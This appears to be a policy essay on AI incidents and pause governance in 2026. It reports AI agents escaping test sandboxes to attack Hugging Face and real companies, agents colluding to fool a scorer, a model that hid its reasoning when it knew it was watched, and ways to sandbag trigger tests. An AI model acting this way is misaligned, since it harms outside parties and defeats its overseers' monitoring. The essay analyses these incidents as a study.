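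There is a strong case for blaming the tests for the break-ins involving Irregular. The models had orders to hack a target, the target's name led to a real company in some of the tests, and Anthropic had told its models that nothing they could reach was real. A human contestant given the same false information might have done the same. There is also some reason to blame the test in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had unintentionally given agents tasks that were probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. When OpenAI later added the software and instructions that its customers' models run with, attacks on infrastructure in the test became more than 100 times rarer.

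OpenAI's agents had to break through several barriers to get out of the test, and many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined the attack on it. Some refused to take part. One hesitated, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, although that agent had no authority to approve an attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. The agents had misunderstood the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test checked only for the flag, which many of them had obtained days earlier, so the attack gained them nothing.

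Anthropic's transcripts are mixed as well. Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that the company was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful program would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet was not real and published the program, which ran on 15 outside systems. The newest model stopped on its own, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one. Anthropic sees a hopeful trend in this but acknowledges that the three incidents differed and were not an experiment.

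The two explanations are also connected. OpenAI trained the research model while its sandboxes were leaking, and found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent or more serious as training went on. Some of the cheating earned rewards, which taught the model to cheat more. A configuration error in May may therefore have given the model lasting tendencies by July.

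*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that OpenAI still wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security alone will prevent a repeat. The July restart supports their doubt. OpenAI repaired the holes it had found, which is the right response to a configuration error, but the agents found others in about a day.

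If a company thinks the test was at fault, it will check its sandboxes, hold its suppliers to the same standard and resume once the flaw is fixed. If it suspects the model, it must also quarantine the weights, examine other models trained in the same way, treat the model's own records as unreliable, and see evidence of better behaviour before restarting. OpenAI took most of these extra steps after 20 July, and stopped work on models derived from the one responsible.

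Nobody can tell in the first hour which explanation is right, so the plan should start from the more dangerous one, that the model was at fault. If somebody had simply left a connection open, the developer loses a few days of work on one model. But if the model was at fault and the developer only closed the connection, the model will try to find another way out as soon as the test resumes. Google's defence, that its model stopped, is the least suitable basis for a plan, because the company was testing the model to find out what it would do and couldn't yet rely on it to stop.

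## Plans to slow down or stop

OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets staff halt one experiment. Halting work on a whole generation of models is a much bigger decision, because a company can lose its lead, and it takes more than half an hour to make well. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, then argued that their rivals should do the same.

### How a stop plan works, and how it fails

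A company that wants to be able to stop has to decide in advance how much danger calls for a stop, how to measure that danger, who decides, which work stops and which continues, and what must be true before the stopped work resumes.

The wording of a threshold matters because people will argue about it under pressure, and they can agree that it has been reached but disagree on the evidence. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. After METR published its assessment of the company on 5 November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already, Mowshowitz reports. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

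Tests can fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold is clear. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was in a safety test. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of safety, because the model may behave differently when there is no sign that anyone is watching. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A stop plan therefore also has to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive.

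The people who decide whether to stop usually have a lot to lose by stopping, and they have the most to lose when the model is unusually capable, which is also when a stop is most likely to be necessary. They may also stop the wrong activity. Pretraining now takes only a small share of the leading companies' computing, so a company that stops only pretraining can keep improving its models in other ways. Finally, the condition for resuming may be too loose to be useful, such as "when we are satisfied", which no outsider can check.

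### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Meanwhile, the company ran smaller training jobs to test the models' behavior and the new safeguards. It also prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure systems.

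This pause was fairly well designed because the smaller runs could produce the evidence OpenAI needed to decide about the large one. A company that halts everything may learn nothing during the pause. However, OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. Altman explained that progress had accelerated and that the company had promised to step in when its models began to outpace its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

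In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". By 30 November the company was referring to this pause in the past tense, but its statement did not explain which safeguards had allowed it to end the pause.

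The week after it stopped training, OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI called this a delay at the time, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and seems to have dropped the earlier version.

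Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing training, because the company had already paid for the model and could have started selling it. But the public doesn't know what standard the model had to meet, or how far short it fell. Incidents explain the timing of both pauses better than any long-held belief about AGI does.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

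Anthropic made three changes, which Amodei described on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, and is using the extra six weeks or more to work on security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

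UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of employees had already moved to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei conceded that this would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

| | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
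|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents that exceeded their instructions | A higher standard for security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Every new model that advances the frontier |
| What halts | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model | The new model's use in capabilities research |
| What continues | Presumably work on less capable models | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | Safety research with the new model, and all research with older ones |
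| When it ends | When OpenAI is confident in its added safeguards | In January, or later if progress disappoints | After two weeks |

Anthropic alone judges each of these. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer who has followed Anthropic's warnings for years, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The distinction is unclear because some research, such as a better way to find errors in training code, helps with both safety and capabilities.

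As evidence that the delay is real, the same post cites Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, eleven days after they started trading. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

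Marketing could explain the announcement, which was very visible and came soon after a sale of shares. It explains the decision itself less well, because Anthropic first disclosed the decision as a risk, in a document meant to warn share buyers. The best explanation for the 14-day wait is belief in recursive self-improvement. No law, customer or known incident required the wait, and it makes sense only to someone who expects each model to help build the next. Anthropic also gives up little by waiting, so the wait is better evidence of what its leaders expect than of how much they would give up.

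### How six weeks can shrink to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the training delay. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. The group thinks its model slightly understates this effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The difference arises because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep running experiments and finding better training methods during the six weeks. When pretraining starts in January, it will use those methods and should produce a better model than the November run would have. Chips that would have been used for pretraining can do other work in the meantime. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks.

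A simplified calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, and it arrives *D* days late. The setback to research as a whole is then

delay = *D* × *g* / (1 + *g*)

If the new model speeds up research by 6%, a 42-day wait for it sets research back by 2.4 days. The setback is 8.4 days if the speedup is 25%, and 21 days if the model doubles the speed of research. An estimate of two or three days is therefore reasonable if the next model is a modest improvement on one Anthropic already has, but much too low if it is a large improvement.

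The estimate also covers only the training delay and assumes that Anthropic's research continues as before, though moving more than a hundred people to safety work should slow capabilities research somewhat. Lifland's figure is a median across simulated futures, some of which have much longer delays.

Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", and he and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The next Claude model will arrive about six weeks late, which gives Anthropic that much longer to secure the weights and work on alignment before the model exists. The delay is therefore a reasonable way to prepare for one model, but it gives the rest of the world only a few more days before somebody builds a dangerous system.

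The 14-day wait has a larger effect in these forecasts, although it is shorter, because it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research far more than the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's forecasting model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Wait before each new model may assist research | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
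|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The last column is Gould and Bostock's, and the other two are Lifland's. They used the same model, so their agreement is not independent support. Lifland also generously assumes that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. A company could avoid most of the wait by updating its models in many small steps, none of which counted as a significant advance.

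Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The law he proposed in November would add about four months, by Gould and Bostock's figures.

### Why companies hesitate to stop alone

A company that stops work still has expenses and falls behind its rivals. 80,000 Hours argues that every week of delay gives a competitor the chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November 2026 and showed no sign of slowing. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week halt to all work would use up half of a three-month lead.

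OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and still keep safeguards that are more protective than its rival's. These conditions make the clause stricter than 80,000 Hours suggests when it reads it as permission to cut corners because someone else did. The clause still makes one company's safeguards depend partly on another's. OpenAI has also long promised to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first, but that plan would end a race by helping the rival reach AGI.

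Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had not introduced their own rules, though Anthropic had hoped they would. And some of the safeguards it had promised for later models, such as protection against the most capable states, were probably more than any single company could provide. In place of the old promise, Anthropic said it would delay development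 if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The first condition makes some sense, because only a pause by the leader slows the frontier. But the leading models are so close in capability that a company can nearly always doubt whether it is ahead. A cautious company could also treat the first reason as grounds for stopping, because tests that can't show whether a model is dangerous can't show that it is safe either.

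The best defence of the change predates it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should treat their "if-then" commitments, which say what a company will do if a model gains a certain ability, as early drafts to try out and revise, because waiting for fully researched rules could take decades. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, suggested that critics look at how often companies revise these policies and whether they resolve open questions. This is sensible advice for a test procedure, but it works less well for a promise to stop, which is valuable mainly because it binds the company when stopping has become expensive.

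Fear of China is the other common reason not to stop. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for not explaining why he thinks safe development is possible or how the company would find out that it wasn't.

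ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers wouldn't necessarily overtake American ones that slowed down. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models' answers, published ideas and stolen secrets, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Because training computation grows about fivefold a year, a company that gave up half of its computing would fall back only to where it had been about five months earlier. That would still use up most of a seven-month lead, and the argument depends on Chinese developers not using the time to find methods of their own.

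### Proposals for slowing down together

If no company wants to stop first, an agreement or a law could make them stop together. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, nearly half of them from Anthropic. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300.

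The statement's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, without asking anyone to slow down now. This helps explain why so many senior people could sign it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's endorsement, in which the company said that society needs such tools to have time to prepare.

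In September, Amodei went further and proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He conceded that some coordination between rivals is "legally challenging" without government help, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

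In November he proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. An expert agency could extend the wait and could also block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

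A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress in October was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under that test, the government could act only when a disaster was close, which is late for an irreversible danger. Anthropic has not said which version it will lobby for.

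OpenAI's proposal from the same day uses thresholds instead of waiting times. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build models beyond each threshold. For the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November. Starting with monitoring is sensible because Astra's behaviour in its safety tests suggests that developers are closer to losing this safeguard than any other.

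Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, is more doubtful. A perplexity of eight means that a model's predictions of the next fragment of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely fragments. The figure depends on the text and on how a developer cuts it into fragments, so it is hard to compare between companies. It also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki conceded, so a developer could produce a far more capable model without crossing the threshold.

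The AI Futures Project prefers numerical rules that an auditor can check. The simplest option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing power to answer customers' requests. A milder version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish that research so that they gain nothing by disguising capabilities work as safety research. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

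Each of these has loopholes, and the group describes several. A company could stockpile training data before a pause begins, or have an outside firm generate data with its models and sell it back as a customer. It could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger stricter limits. The group hopes that auditors with employee-like access would catch most of this.

### Critics on both sides

Lifland thinks the proposals are a step in the right direction but far too small. The AI Futures Project believes that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and that the world therefore needs many years of slower progress, which only an agreement with China could provide. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resuming slowly if negotiations fail.

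Häggström compared AI developers to a driver in thick fog near a cliff, and accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting to slow down when he should stop the car. Later, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculated that if Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by 84 days. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

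That argument is strong if one company's halt would delay the disaster, but much weaker if a rival would cause it a few weeks later anyway. People who think both companies are reckless see little to lose if one stops, while people who think the more careful company would be the one stopping have more to fear. The two sides therefore disagree more about how careful the companies are than about whether a slower pace would be safer.

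Other critics think that slowing down would do harm. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Like Sacks, he expects costly rules to protect the richest companies from competition. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a company trying to catch up would have to start paying to comply just as it became a serious rival.

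Fist and Khan worry about what governments would do in a panic. They point to a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also prevent existing AI from curing diseases or raising living standards. They want officials to set thresholds now and, if one is crossed, to move people and computing from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms. They would reject any measure that penalised the more careful companies or created a regulator that somebody was likely to misuse.

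The forecasts weaken the objection about delayed cures. If a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, it probably delays the cures that superintelligence might find by no more than that. Le Pogam's first objection is more serious, because a badly designed regulator could last for decades.

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, do not seem interested so far. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. In *ModelTalk*, on ChinaTalk's podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised the more practical difficulty that nobody can measure where the frontier is.

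### The geneticists who stopped

Molecular biologists managed a voluntary pause in 1974, just after learning to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria related to those in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

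In July 1974, Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter, backed by the National Academy of Sciences, asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued. The pause would last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

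The voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that rose with the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms. The biologist Sydney Brenner also argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments showed that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

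The geneticists had a threshold that anyone could apply, because a researcher knows whether she is putting a toxin gene into a bacterium. An AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. The geneticists' field was also small, most of its American members depended on a few public funders who could cut off their grants, and no company yet had a product to sell.

In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for insulin and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved molecule. The NIH's rules just about held, but competition had begun to strain them within two years of Asilomar.

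The meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret programme to make weapons with the same techniques. The closest parallel to AI is that a voluntary pause among researchers did not stop a state that saw a military advantage.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project considered a far more serious reason to stop than anything at Asilomar. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

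Hans Bethe soon found that the losses should be much larger than the gains. In August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller also concluded that a reaction was unlikely to spread by itself at any temperature. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Oppenheimer had travelled to tell Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, about the danger. Compton recalled in his 1956 memoir that they agreed nobody must ever build a bomb unless the theorists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Work on the bomb continued while the theorists calculated.

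A more famous version of the rule, which includes a number, appeared in an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in The American Weekly in March 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. No wartime document is known to contain that threshold, and Compton's memoir gives no number. Bethe, who did the early calculation, rejected the story in 1976, saying the physicists had found that the reaction was impossible and had never worked out a probability. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have offered a figure to make a physical argument easier to grasp.

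The number has remained influential anyway. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. Current proposals would allow far more risk than three in a million. The AI Futures Project gives a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month as an example of a possible legal limit, which is more than 3,000 times as high. The group admits that this is enormous, but fears that even 1% may be hard to achieve.

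Bethe could do without a probability because physicists already understood how hot gas gains and loses energy. Good theorists could still overlook something. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. AI developers have no equation that compares a model's chance of escaping with the strength of its safeguards. Until they have one, anyone who sets a limit of 1% or three in a million must rely on judgement to decide whether a model meets it.

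## Who has authority when AGI or a crisis arrives

If nobody can calculate how dangerous a model is, a company has to decide in advance whose judgement will count. OpenAI first tried to plan for AGI in this way in 2018, when it was still a non-profit and had no products to sell.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety. It promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

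OpenAI's Charter says when the company would assist a rival, but not who estimates the rival's chances of building AGI or who decides whether its values are good enough. OpenAI has a strong interest in judging that the rival fails both tests. The Charter also doesn't define "assisting", which could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over model weights.

Anthropic is probably the rival that best fits the description. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of the Charter while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, which is within the Charter's time limit. But the promise covers only a rival that would build AGI first, and the leading companies are so close that OpenAI can always say it is not behind.

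The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the Charter's conditional promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead, but it doesn't specify a trigger or commit the company to stop competing. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman doesn't mention the Charter, so the company may think the promise still stands.

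Belief in AGI best explains OpenAI's original promise, since no law, customer or incident prompted it. OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise, but keeping it in 2026 could mean giving up a business with hundreds of billions of dollars committed to computing.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI also wrote AGI into a contract, which is harder to drop than a statement of principles. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the parties then changed the terms several times.

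| Version | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no commercial rights to the AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI, but only once its systems can generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, which also loses access to confidential research methods. Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products until 2032, even those that come after AGI |
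| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |

The early version of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI declare that it had reached AGI, even though OpenAI stood to benefit from the declaration. The profit test, which The Information reported in 2024, protected Microsoft from a hasty or cynical declaration, but because it defined AGI by profit, a model too dangerous to sell might never have qualified.

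The expert panel was a better judge, but OpenAI (2025) announced it without saying who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) said that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead, which seems right for the payments. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so part of the clause may still apply to them.

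None of the published terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required anyone to stop training, secure the model weights or inform a government when AGI arrived. The AGI clause set out who would own AGI and get paid for it. OpenAI's leaders probably included it because they expected AGI, and the two companies seem to have removed it for commercial reasons. OpenAI cited greater certainty as a reason for the change, and it is hard for a company to raise money when the value of its largest contract depends on a term with no agreed definition.

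### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal authority than most boards. It belonged to a non-profit, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive by a majority vote, without consulting any investor.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

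By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees were motivated by money as well as loyalty, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return and considered suing. The board appointed two interim chief executives within three days, and the first of them, Mira Murati, joined the campaign to bring Altman back. Late on Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

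The directors controlled OpenAI as a legal entity, but most of its value lay in staff who could leave. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. The AGI clause would not have prevented this, because nobody claimed that GPT-4 was AGI. If the directors had held firm, they would have been left with little more than the name, and the research would have continued under an owner with no special duty to humanity.

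The directors also made it easy for staff to side against them, because they gave no specific example of what Altman had done and had no successor the staff would accept. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI found that the board had acted within its powers, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a board can't enforce an unexplained decision against nearly all of its staff, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a board ordered a halt and could show employees why a model was dangerous. Some employees would probably still put the value of their shares first, but far fewer might sign a letter opposing the board.

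That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge, according to Sutskever's 2025 testimony. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a safety-minded rival, and the discussion was unrelated to the trigger in the Charter.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's investors and clients asked that same weekend whether this could happen to them. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, TIME reports. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a repeat at Anthropic.

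Two months earlier, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had described the company's alternative, in which five people with no financial stake in Anthropic would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders created it because they believed AI might soon become immensely powerful. This explanation is believable because no law required the arrangement and few companies give such power to people who can't profit from it.

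The stock-market filing of October 2026 made Anthropic's founders a second centre of power, alongside the trust. The trust holds a special share that elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four founders can decide how to vote that share. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

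Share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* suggest that the founders own about a tenth of the company between them. Their control comes from a special vote, which they will keep even after giving away 80% of their holdings, as each has pledged to do. The vote has no expiry date and ends only once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The directors will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI*).

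The founders' share is much weaker evidence of belief in AGI than the trust is. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the filing and found that the first didn't contain the founders' share, which the company added while preparing to sell shares. Founders of technology companies also often keep control through such shares. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

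### Who could stop a training run at Anthropic

Suppose that a new Claude model behaves alarmingly during training, and people at the top of the company disagree about whether to continue.

| Who | What they can do | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Stop or continue the run the same day | The board |
| Board | Order or cancel a halt, or replace the chief executive | The trust or the founders, by replacing the directors that each elects |
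| Trust | Replace the directors it elects | The founders and employees, acting together |
| Founders | Replace the other directors and decide most shareholder votes | Nobody in the company, while at least three remain |
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares | |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out that the trust can't itself order a halt or dismiss Amodei. If its directors refused to act, the trustees would have to remove them, find replacements and wait for the new board to meet. That could work for a dispute lasting weeks, but it is too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents did their damage in two and a half days.

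In early October 2026 the trust did not have a majority on Anthropic's board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so if the board had split evenly over a halt he opposed, he would have won unless a conflict of interest barred him from voting. Because the trust has a majority of only one even when the board is full, an emergency arrangement that depends on that majority needs vacancies to be filled quickly.

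Critics have long doubted the trust's independence. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. The company's founding documents contained no such power in October, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the stock-market filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through their own class of shares, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

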